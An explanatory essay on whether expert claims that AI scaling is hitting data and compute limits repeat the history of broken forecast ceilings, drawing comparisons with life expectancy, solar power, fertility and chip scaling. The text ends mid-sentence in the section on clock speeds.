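# Do Expert Claims of Hard Limits on AI Progress Repeat the History of Broken Ceilings?

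## What does it mean to say that AI progress will hit a limit?

Artificial intelligence has advanced since about 2020 mostly through scaling, which means building systems with ever more data and computation. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the field. It published its third report, by a twelve-person panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reprints in full the panel's first takeaway, which is that scaling powered the chief advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints". According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel's members think that new high-quality data is running short and that computation for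 the largest models costs too much. The headline of Constantin's article was blunter, describing scaling as "running out of road".

The best-known expert claims of limits in other fields concern human life expectancy. Experts repeatedly named a ceiling (a level it would not pass), and the longest-lived countries went past it, sometimes within years. Are the current claims that AI is short of data, short of computation or levelling off repeating that pattern? The AI100 panel also had doubts about forecasting. It noted that few people had predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today, and it warned readers that its report would be out of date by the time they read it. Eight days after the report was published, Wooldridge gave a talk at Stanford that covered, among other things, why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go, according to the notice in Stanford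 HAI's *AI100* (2026).

Much of the disagreement about limits arises because "AI progress" can refer to what developers put into a system, how well the system predicts text, or what the finished product can do. These do not have to level off at the same time.

### How developers build a language model

Most of the claims concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model runs through a very large body of text and its internal numbers are adjusted at each point so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since predictable text takes less room to store. In his account, most other techniques harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

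In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success, so that whatever worked becomes more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. He treats it as separate from anything that pretraining measures. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka divides the work slightly differently in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). He writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software that supplies the model with tools and files, lets it apply the knowledge to a job.

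Computation also matters after training. A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and longer chains of steps often produce better answers. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Reasoning models are models trained to use long chains of steps well, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.

*AI scaling*, an overview page from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists compute, power and data as inputs to AI progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers spend on training a model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train. He added that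 people tend to guess too high. The remaining input is better methods, which get more out of the same text and machines. This is one reason outsiders' guesses about compute go wrong.

A resource limit comes from a shortage of text, chips, power or money. A method limit is the point at which one technique stops improving, though another may replace it.

### Pretraining loss

Developers track pretraining with a single number, the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. It is the model's average error in predicting text that it did not see in training, so lower is better. In Raschka's example, "I really like chocolate", the model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every other word, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

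With made-up probabilities the sum goes like this. Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 1/10 after "I", gives "like" 1/2 after "I really", and gives "chocolate" 1/20 after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average is 2.00. If a better model raises "chocolate" to 1/10 and leaves the rest alone, the average drops to 1.77. Raising e to the power of the loss turns it into perplexity, which one can read as the number of equally likely words among which the model is in effect choosing: 7.4 for the weaker model, 5.9 for the better one. (Real models work on tokens, which are often fragments of words, and developers average over far more text.)

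A model's loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, an objection raised in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). So losses from different laboratories are not directly comparable, although the slope of each laboratory's own curve is still informative. Loss can also fail completely to reflect usefulness. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would assign probability zero to every word containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite.

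### The scaling law

Researchers who train a family of models at different sizes find that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. They call the fitted formula a scaling law, and a common form is

L = L0 + a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. L0 is the loss that no amount of compute removes. It exists because text is partly unpredictable: after "I really like" a perfect predictor would still have to spread its bets over chocolate, jazz and thousands of other things. Everything above L0 is the reducible loss, and the law describes how that part shrinks.

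If b = 0.1, for example, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.1), or about 79%, of the reducible loss.

| Training compute | Reducible loss left | Removed by the latest tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 100% | |
| 10× | 79% | 21 points |
| 100× | 63% | 16 points |
| 1,000× | 50% | 13 points |
| 10,000× | 40% | 10 points |

Each halving of the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the compute. The formula has included these steeply diminishing returns from the start, but under it, more compute always reduces the loss further. Each tenfold increase removes 21% of the remaining reducible loss and costs ten times as much as the previous increase. The cost would stop a developer, and the AI100 panel's complaint about compute is in fact about cost.

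If a laboratory multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, the law predicts that loss will fall quickly, then more slowly, then hardly at all, even though nothing about the process has changed. Someone who looks only at the chart will say that progress is levelling off. A faster fall in loss is harder to explain with a single curve and steadily growing compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss in OpenAI's measurements fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The most likely explanations are better methods or a change in the data.

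In January 2025, Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that there was growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and warned that governments in the United States, Europe and China were writing AI laws on the assumption that it was not. In terms of the formula, a wall could mean either that the loss is close to L0, so little reducible loss remains, or that C has stopped growing because money, chips or text have run short. Nobody can check the first possibility directly, because nobody knows where L0 lies for real text. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists this "unknown floor" among the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

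Even if we knew the lowest loss a model could reach, we would not know what it could do at that loss, because the law predicts only loss. After seeing OpenAI's chart, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Measures of what a model can do

Researchers usually test models' ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Scores on a benchmark start low, climb, and stop near 100%, or somewhat below it if the benchmark contains errors. The curve therefore flattens even if the models keep improving. Two newer measures are designed to avoid this problem.

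METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. The METR researcher David Rein explained the method to Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR has people with the relevant expertise attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so that one very slow worker does not skew the result too much. Where it has no human attempts, it estimates the time. At the easy end, picking out which of several files probably contains a password takes a person a few seconds, and GPT-2, from 2019, could do it. Writing a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. At the hard end, a machine-learning engineer needs roughly eight hours to repair a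 neural network whose internal word representations somebody has scrambled.

Filan pressed Rein on whether the time a task takes is the same as its difficulty. Someone who can solve a simple differential equation may do it in no more time than most people need to multiply 67 by 34, yet the equation seems harder. Rein largely accepted this, and said that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the ability to carry a job through many steps. The tasks are also mostly software work, partly because a program can check the results.

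The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on a common scale. A model that answers harder questions scores higher, even if it was never tested on the easy ones. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model can therefore be scored on any subset of the benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scores about 143, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154. Like IQ points, ECI points have no natural meaning. The step from 130 to 140 need not be as large a gain as the step from 140 to 150, so a bend in an ECI curve can come from the scale rather than from a change in the pace of progress.

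### Exponentials and sigmoids

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Time horizons have grown this way. In September 2025 Rein put their doubling time at seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* gives a figure nearer 3.5 months for recent models. Nothing on a finite planet grows exponentially forever, and the usual alternative is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a final height. Each month adds more than the last until the curve reaches its inflection point, at half that height, and then each month adds less.

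The early part of a sigmoid is nearly identical to an exponential. For example, a time horizon that starts at one hour could keep doubling at a constant rate, or it could start growing at that same rate but follow a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours.

| Doubling periods | Exponential | Sigmoid, ceiling 1,000 hours | Sigmoid, ceiling 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
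| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After two periods the three curves differ by less than 5%, a gap that measurement error would easily hide, although one of the ceilings is ten times higher than the other and the exponential has none. The percentage by which a sigmoid falls below its matching exponential exactly equals the percentage of its final height that it has reached, so it is 1% below at 1% of its final height and 50% below at the inflection point. A forecaster whose data fit a clean exponential therefore cannot rule out a ceiling or work out its height from those data. Forecasters can estimate an extrapolated limit, one inferred only from the shape of past data, once the bend is well under way, but the estimate assumes that no new technique starts a fresh curve. If one does, the apparent ceiling was a plateau, a stretch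 in which the quantity stopped rising for a while.

### A limit on an input and a limit on ability

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports these scores and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Someone who tracked only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI made no progress between the two models. GPT-4.5, a much larger model with a clearly lower loss than either, scores 137, according to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026).

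The comparison does not settle which later ingredient was responsible. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, when its measures of ability also began to climb faster. The comparison also does not show that pretraining has stopped mattering. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that when the loss of the underlying pretrained model is held fixed, the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models rise 52% as fast as the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, a complete halt in pretraining would slow progress by about half but not stop it.

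It also matters which input runs out. A shortage of human-written text mainly affects pretraining. A shortage of chips or power affects every stage, since pretraining, reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning all run on the same kind of machine. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel expects progress to come now from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. But longer reasoning uses more compute, one of the two inputs the panel considers scarce.

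## What happened to the predicted ceilings on human life expectancy?

Demographers have argued over a ceiling on human life for about a century, long enough to test both the predicted ceilings and the case against them. The argument concerns two quantities that are easy to confuse. Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years newborns would live if they faced one calendar year's death rates at every age throughout their lives. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age any person reaches. Wilmoth, in *In Search of Limits*, wrote in the 1990s that two beliefs had acquired "an almost mythical status": that life expectancy cannot rise above about 85 years, and that no human can live beyond about 120. Either belief could be false while the other is true. Most of the famous broken ceilings were limits on life expectancy.

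### The record line

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, tested the idea of a ceiling by tracking best-practice life expectancy, the highest national life expectancy in the world in a given year, from 1840. The record for women rose from a little more than 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan at the end of the series. The rise was nearly linear, with a fitted slope of 0.243 years per year, or almost three months every year, and the line accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the record. The men's record also rose in a straight line but a little more slowly, at 0.222 years per year, so women's lead grew from two years to six.

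"Broken Limits to Life Expectancy" tracks the record, meaning the highest life expectancy of any country in a given year, because it shows what people can achieve with existing knowledge. If the leading countries were nearing a ceiling, the record would rise more and more slowly, but it had not slowed in 160 years.

Life expectancy in a single country rises less steadily than the record, and Oeppen and Vaupel thought this had misled forecasters. A country that starts far behind gains quickly while it catches up, then slows to the leaders' pace, and may later fall behind again. American women were about ten years below the record in 1900, less than a year below it in 1950 and about five years below it in 2000. The record rose by about 12 years in each half of the century, so American women must have gained about 21 years in the first half and only about 8 in the second. Their gains slowed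 because the United States had caught up with the leaders and then lost ground to them, but on a chart of American figures alone the slowdown looks like the approach to a ceiling.

### Three ceilings

In 1928, the American statistician Louis Dublin published a ceiling on life expectancy. According to Oeppen and Vaupel, he estimated the lowest mortality rate he thought each age group could ever reach, combined these rates, and arrived at a life expectancy of 64.75 years for both men and women. Life expectancy in the United States was then about 57. Dublin had no data from New Zealand, where life expectancy for women (not counting Maori women) had already reached 65.93 years in 1921.

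There is some reason to doubt the New Zealand figure. Vallin and Meslé's *Highest Life Expectancies* excludes New Zealand from its record series because the women were few, mostly emigrants from Europe, and unusually healthy. Excluding them does little to defend Dublin's ceiling, however, since the line the paper fits to the remaining countries reaches 64.75 years in about 1925.

Norman Ryder derived a ceiling in 1975 by a different method, which Wilmoth recounts. As life expectancy rises, ages at death bunch together, and this relation was almost exactly linear in the standard model tables that demographers used. Ryder extended the line to the point where everyone would die at the same age, which was 85.6 years for women and 82.5 for men. He did not press this as a forecast, though James Fries argued in 1980 for a characteristic human lifespan of around 85 on similar grounds. Life expectancy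 for Japanese women had reached 86 by 2010, according to Human Progress' *Life expectancy has continued to rise in the longest lived countries*, even though their ages at death still varied.

In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky, now at the University of Illinois Chicago, and two colleagues took much the same approach as Dublin and estimated what life expectancy would be if death rates fell by amounts they found plausible. They concluded that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years "unless major breakthroughs occur in controlling the fundamental rate of aging". Japanese women passed this cap in 1996. The exception for breakthroughs does not explain this, because nobody had slowed ageing in those six years. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, says that nobody even put a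 strategy for slowing ageing into practice between 1990 and 2019.

Oeppen and Vaupel calculated that the ceilings published from 1928 to 1990 had been exceeded, on average, five years after publication. That average includes only ceilings that had already been exceeded, and they acknowledged that some recent ones had not been. Five years is therefore too short an estimate of how long ceilings last in general. Ryder's ceiling of 85.6 years, for example, had still not been exceeded in 2002, 27 years after he calculated it.

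### Why the forecasters were wrong

Dublin stated that he made his calculations "in the light of present knowledge and without intervention of radical innovations". He expected the known causes of improvement to continue until they could produce no further gains, and he allowed for no others.

Until about 1950, most of the gain in life expectancy came from falling death rates among the young. After that, it came increasingly from falling death rates among people over 65. Oeppen and Vaupel report that a Japanese woman of 65 could expect 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more around 2000, and that her chance of living to 100 rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Much of this later progress came from a fall in deaths from cardiovascular disease. Siegel (2005), in *The Great Debate on the Outlook for Human Longevity*, called the speed at which deaths from it and other chronic diseases fell in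 the 1970s and 1980s "unanticipated and unprecedented". Vallin and Meslé think nobody in the 1950s or 1960s could have foreseen that Japan would take the life expectancy record, since Japan took the lead by benefiting quickly from this same change.

The forecasters had some excuse, because there was little progress against death in old age before 1950, even in Sweden, which has some of the best records. An 85-year-old Swedish woman had a 17% risk of dying within the year in 1950 and a 7% risk in 2018, according to *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, a 2021 review by Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher. Demographers also had no usable death rates for people over 85 until the 1990s, according to the review. The evidence in 1950 did show that medicine could save the young but do little for the very old, and the forecasters' mistake was to assume this would not change.

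Official forecasters then built the belief in a limit into their method. They picked an ultimate life expectancy not far above the best current figure and drew a curve from the present level to that limit, so every forecast necessarily showed gains slowing down. Vaupel and colleagues found that this method had consistently produced forecasts that were too low. Governments use these forecasts to plan pensions and health care, and Oeppen and Vaupel complained that low forecasts gave politicians an excuse to put off painful changes.

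Oeppen and Vaupel proposed to extend the record line instead, which would bring record life expectancy to 100 in about 2060. American women would have a life expectancy of between 92.5 and 101.5 in 2070, depending on how far they then trailed the record, while the US Social Security Administration had forecast 83.9. But Oeppen and Vaupel had no theory of why the line was straight, and almost twenty years later Vaupel and colleagues still wrote that the causes of the rise "are not well understood". Extending a straight line without knowing what produces it assumes, as Ryder's calculation did, that the past will continue.

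### The line bends

Vallin and Meslé (2009), in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, extended the record of highest life expectancies back to 1750 and found that a single straight line did not fit it. Their later paper excludes early Norwegian data and New Zealand's, gives the slope of each segment, and links each change of slope to a change in what was keeping people alive.

| Period | Years of life gained per calendar year | Source of the gains |
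| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1790 | 0.005 | Almost no gain |
| 1790–1885 | 0.117 | First successes against famine and infection |
| 1886–1960 | 0.324 | Immunisation and antibiotics, after Pasteur |
| Since 1960 | 0.227 | Falling deaths from cardiovascular disease |

Vaupel and colleagues answered that the slope since 1960 agrees with the slope of the original line. This is nearly true, since the two lines end up only about one year of life apart over sixty years. But it matters more that the slope changed whenever one source of gains took over from another, because nothing guarantees that the next stretch will be as steep. Vallin and Meslé had already noticed that progress among Japanese women had clearly slowed over the previous ten years, and they said that another bend in the record would not be very surprising.

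The record since 2000 looks like such a bend. It was almost 85 years when Oeppen and Vaupel wrote in 2002, and Vaupel and colleagues put it at just over 87 in 2017. The record rose by two to three years over that period, while the 2002 line rose by about four. Vaupel and colleagues reported that the old slope persisted with the new data, but 17 low points at the end barely change a line fitted to 177 years of data. The slowdown would be smaller if the record included Hong Kong, where women have outlived Japanese women since 2013. Both research teams leave Hong Kong out because it is not a country.

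In October 2024, Olshansky and three colleagues returned to the question in *Nature Aging*, examining death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus the United States and Hong Kong. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, gains in life expectancy slowed in almost all of these places and sped up only in South Korea and Hong Kong. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Lifespan Might Be About to Hit a Ceiling, Experts Say* puts the pace at about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 and 1.5 in the 2010s, with virtually no gain in the United States.

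Slowing in one country could be the illusion that Oeppen and Vaupel described, in which a country that lagged behind finishes catching up. That explanation is much less plausible when Japan, Switzerland, Australia and France slow down together. However, the 2024 paper tested for "radical life extension", defined as about 0.3 extra years of life expectancy per year. That is steeper than Oeppen and Vaupel's 0.243, so a country that matched their trend exactly would have failed the test. A pace of 1.5 years per decade, or 0.15 per year, falls short of both standards.

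The paper also explains why each additional year of life expectancy is harder to gain. People who would once have died at 60 now die at 85 or 90, and at those ages a person who survives one disease soon develops another. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity site lifespan.io, reports the paper's figures. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require death rates from all causes to fall by 20.3%, and raising men's from 82 to 83 would require a fall of 9.5%.

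Olshansky regards the result as "a definitive yes" to his 1990 paper, which had also said that life expectancy at birth was highly unlikely to exceed 85. Japanese women now have a life expectancy above 87. For men and women together, the 88 and 82 in the paper's own example average 85, and at that level the forecast has held up fairly well for more than three decades. The paper's well-known cap of 35 further years at age 50, however, was exceeded within six years.

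Researchers who hope for much longer lives mostly accept that the gains have slowed. Steven Austad, a biologist who bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born, called the paper compelling on the recent past but said it changed nothing about the bet. The longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey agreed that large gains need a breakthrough against ageing, but objected that the authors gave no grounds for calling one implausible. The authors wrote that their limits "are not brick walls for longevity". Mair also points out that data on the past cannot show whether an untried treatment will work. The slowdown is therefore well supported, but a biological ceiling is much less so.

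Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe. It rose strongly almost everywhere between 1992 and 2005, and fastest in the regions that had been behind. The gains slowed from 2005 to 2019.

### Following people born in the same year

Each of these figures describes death rates in a single calendar year. A flu epidemic or a war can lower such a figure temporarily without much effect on how long most people end up living. Demographers can avoid this by following a cohort, everyone born in a given year, but they must then wait for the whole cohort to die or forecast the remaining deaths.

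Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) studied 23 high-income countries in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*. Among people born from 1900 to 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. They used six methods to forecast life expectancy for people born from 1939 to 2000. All six showed gains slowing to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, 37% to 52% below the earlier pace, and no cohort was forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100.

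Forecasts like these have often been too low, as Vaupel had complained for years, so the team tested for it. They forecast how long people born from 1919 to 1938 would live, as if they did not know the outcome, then compared the forecasts with what happened. The widely used Lee–Carter method was 2.37 years too low on average. For the cohorts born just after 1938, its forecast is 3.01 years below the old straight line, so the same bias would account for most of that gap. A newer method missed by only 0.36 years, against a gap of 2.75. In the leading countries, no method's past error was large enough to account for the whole slowdown.

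The better evidence for a slowdown comes from the ages at which gains shrank. In Switzerland, often the leading country in the results, 54% of the slowdown comes from children under five and 70% from everyone under 20. The researchers did not have to forecast death rates at those ages, because even the youngest cohort had already turned 20. Improvements among under-fives used to add 0.24 years of life expectancy per birth year and now add 0.07. When the researchers assumed that future death rates would fall twice as fast as their method predicted, Swiss gains rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 of the earlier cohorts.

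A rough calculation from American figures in Siegel's paper shows how much this source of gains has shrunk. At the death rates of 1901, 41% of newborns in the states that registered deaths would have reached 65. If nobody had died before 65, and death rates after that age had stayed the same, life expectancy would have risen from about 49 to 77. At the death rates of 2000, 82% of newborns would reach 65, and preventing every earlier death would have added only about six years, from 77 to 83. Any gain beyond that has to come from keeping people over 65 alive longer.

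Andrade and colleagues do not offer their result as evidence for or against a biological limit. Rich countries have already made nearly all the gains in life expectancy that they can get from preventing child deaths. Mortality tables cannot show whether future medicine can provide another source of gains, as the treatment of heart disease did after 1960.

### The oldest person in the world

The dispute over maximum lifespan was separate from the one over life expectancy. Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, looked at the oldest person to die each year in France, Japan, Britain and the United States. That age rose by about 0.15 years per year until 1994 and then stopped rising. They estimated that the plateau was at about 115 years, and that the chance of anyone dying at over 125 in a given year was less than 1 in 10,000.

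Their data contained only 534 people who had reached 110, and they admitted that the samples were small and noisy. Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122, close to the point where the trend appears to break. A reanalysis, *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, showed that in another database the decline after 1995 was no longer statistically significant once Calment alone was removed, and that the ages of the slightly lower-ranked record holders were still rising. Others replied that too few people had lived past 110 to establish a maximum, as the World Economic Forum (2017) reported. The long survival of Calment's record is not strong evidence of a limit either, since Medford and Vaupel (2019), in *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, estimated a chance of about 25% that it would have lasted as long as it had by then.

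So the case for a fixed maximum lifespan of 115 is weak. Such a maximum would also have little bearing on life expectancy, which could rise by many years without anyone outliving Calment.

### A life expectancy of 100

The 2021 review, Vaupel's last full statement of the optimistic case, was more guarded than the 2002 article. Vaupel and colleagues still thought that forecasters should start by extending the historical trend, and they called experts "abysmally poor" at assessing limits. They pointed out that death had moved to later ages. A Frenchwoman of 70 in 2017 had the same risk of dying as one of 60 in 1967. If the historical pace continued, most children born this millennium would reach 100. But when they ran six extrapolation methods on the same data for Japanese women, the life expectancy forecasts for 2070 ranged from 92.9 to 102.8 years. They thought perhaps the most serious risk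 to their view was that death rates after age 100 have hardly changed. If those rates cannot be reduced substantially, life expectancy will not rise to 100.

Other optimists have narrowed the claim. Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues, in *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, answer yes, but probably only in the world's longest-lived regions. Olshansky, meanwhile, has announced a new ceiling, stating in Gizmodo's *Will Our Average Life Expectancy Ever Reach 100* that no national population can reach a life expectancy of 100 in this century.

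Life expectancy passed the old ceilings, several of them quickly, but the record has also come to rise more slowly than the linear trend Oeppen and Vaupel used to refute them. To reach 100 by 2060, as they suggested it would, record life expectancy would have to rise by about 0.3 years every year from its 2017 level. That is faster than the rate they measured over 160 years and about twice the rate from 2000 to 2017.

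## Why did some predicted ceilings break while others held?

The broken ceilings on life expectancy were based on weak grounds, either the shape of a curve or a forecaster's judgment that no new source of gains would appear. Forecasters in other fields have sometimes had better reasons, such as a resource running short, a technique reaching the end of what it can do, or, occasionally, physics or mathematics ruling something out. A proved limit follows from a law of nature or a theorem, given stated assumptions. Every proved limit described below has held, but some forecasts based on such limits were wrong because somebody later changed the assumptions.

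### Solar power and birth rates

For well over a decade, the central scenario in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook* had yearly solar additions staying roughly flat, while actual additions kept climbing. The outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article on Unearthed, a site run by Greenpeace. The world added 50 GW that year. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the 2018 outlook had yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035. An IEA figure cited in Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) puts additions in 2025 at 634 GW, seven times the amount projected for 2035.

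Greenpeace campaigns for renewable energy, but the pattern does not depend on its choice of numbers. Auke Hoekstra of Eindhoven University of Technology plotted each outlook against the outcome, and in his chart every new projection starts from the latest, higher figure and then runs flat again.

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey compared the IEA's scenarios and found that they differed mainly in how generous they assumed government policy would be. In the 2017 outlook, for instance, assuming that expiring policies would be renewed almost doubled projected yearly installations by 2040. The agency apparently treated policy as the main or only reason people install solar panels, so its projections of yearly installations stayed flat when it held policy constant.

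Factory-made devices, however, get cheaper as the world makes more of them, and the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had installed roughly 500 GW by the end of 2018. Another twenty years at 100 GW a year would bring the total to 2,500 GW, which is 2.3 doublings and implies panels 40–49% cheaper. The flat scenario therefore assumes that annual demand would not grow despite that price drop. Koomey also pointed out that if policy had caused the earlier growth, keeping the same policy should have kept the growth going.

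A cap written into the model may be part of the explanation. Koomey and colleagues had earlier found that the US government's energy model contained several layers of arbitrary limits on wind power, which held it down even in runs with high carbon taxes. Koomey suspected something similar at the IEA but did not show it. The IEA defended its scenarios as assessments of where current policies lead, not forecasts. That is a reply to the charge of failed prediction, but it does not explain why the scenarios missed the fall in costs.

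United Nations demographers have had similar trouble with falling birth rates. A population needs an average of about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. In its 2000 projection, the UN assumed that fertility would climb back towards that level in rich countries where it was well below. South Korea's rate instead fell from about 1.5 in 2000 to 1.2 by 2010 and 0.7 by 2023. According to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink*, the UN still assumes the rate will rebound. Even with the rebound, South Korea's population would drop from about 52 million now to 22 million in 2100.

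Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares UN projections since 2010 with actual fertility in the countries where it fell furthest between 2010 and 2019. The projections did badly, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because picking the countries with the largest falls favors finding forecasts that were too high. Fertility does sometimes recover, so the UN had some precedent for expecting a turn. The OECD's *Fertility* shows France rising from 1.81 to 1.89 before dropping to 1.63, and Germany rising from 1.35 to 1.45. But the UN had no reason to expect a recovery in South Korea at any particular date, and its later projections still assume recoveries. The same OECD table, which takes its future values from the UN, has Italy rising from 1.21 to 1.40.

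Fertility cannot fall below zero, and the world can use only so much solar power, so both curves have to bend eventually. But these limits don't show when the bend will come, and neither does the early part of a sigmoid. In edition after edition, the IEA and the UN forecast that it would begin immediately. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks their forecasts among the worst examples of people expecting a curve to flatten too soon, and recommends that forecasters look instead at the process that produces the trend. In an epidemic, for example, they can estimate where the curve will flatten from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Koomey's use of panel costs is the same kind of reasoning.

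### Chips that kept shrinking and clocks that stopped

Computer chips have a long record of predicted ends, and for many of them the forecasters did understand the process. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon. In one exposure, the finest repeating pattern they can print has a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of

0.25 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. No amount of care in the factory gets around this formula. In the 1970s and 1980s many engineers expected printing with light to fail at features of about 1,000 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and they worked on X-rays and electron beams to replace it. Optical printing went far below that.

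| Light source and optics | λ | NA | Finest half-pitch in one exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ultraviolet, air under the lens | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| Deep ultraviolet, water under the lens | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet, wider optics | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Each row gives a method limit, which is firm for a factory with that equipment. Chipmakers got past each limit by changing a number in the formula, though not always the way they had planned. Around 2000 the industry expected to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm, but dropped the idea when engineers found that a film of water under the lens gave a larger gain with less trouble. Chipmakers also learned to print one layer in several passes, which gets around the limit because it applies only to a single exposure. Extreme ultraviolet light took decades to develop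 and reached mass production in 2019. The machines cost well over $100 million each, and chipmakers buy them because denser chips sell for enough to pay for them.

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor's circuits take per second, did hit a limit. It rose about 800-fold between 1981, when the first IBM PC ran at 4.77 megahertz, and 2004, when Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz. Intel had expected the Pentium 4 design to get to about 10 gigahertz, but it cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. At the earlier pace, clock speeds would have passed 1,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processor that year peaked at 6.2 gigahertz.

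Clock speeds stalled because of heat. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, capacitance falls by the same factor. If they also cut the voltage by 1.4 and raise the frequency by 1.4, each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard described this scaling in 1974, and the industry relied on it for thirty years. By about 2004 engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrink and increase in frequency would leave each transistor using as much power as before. Since twice as many transistors would fit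 into the same area, the heat would double with every generation.

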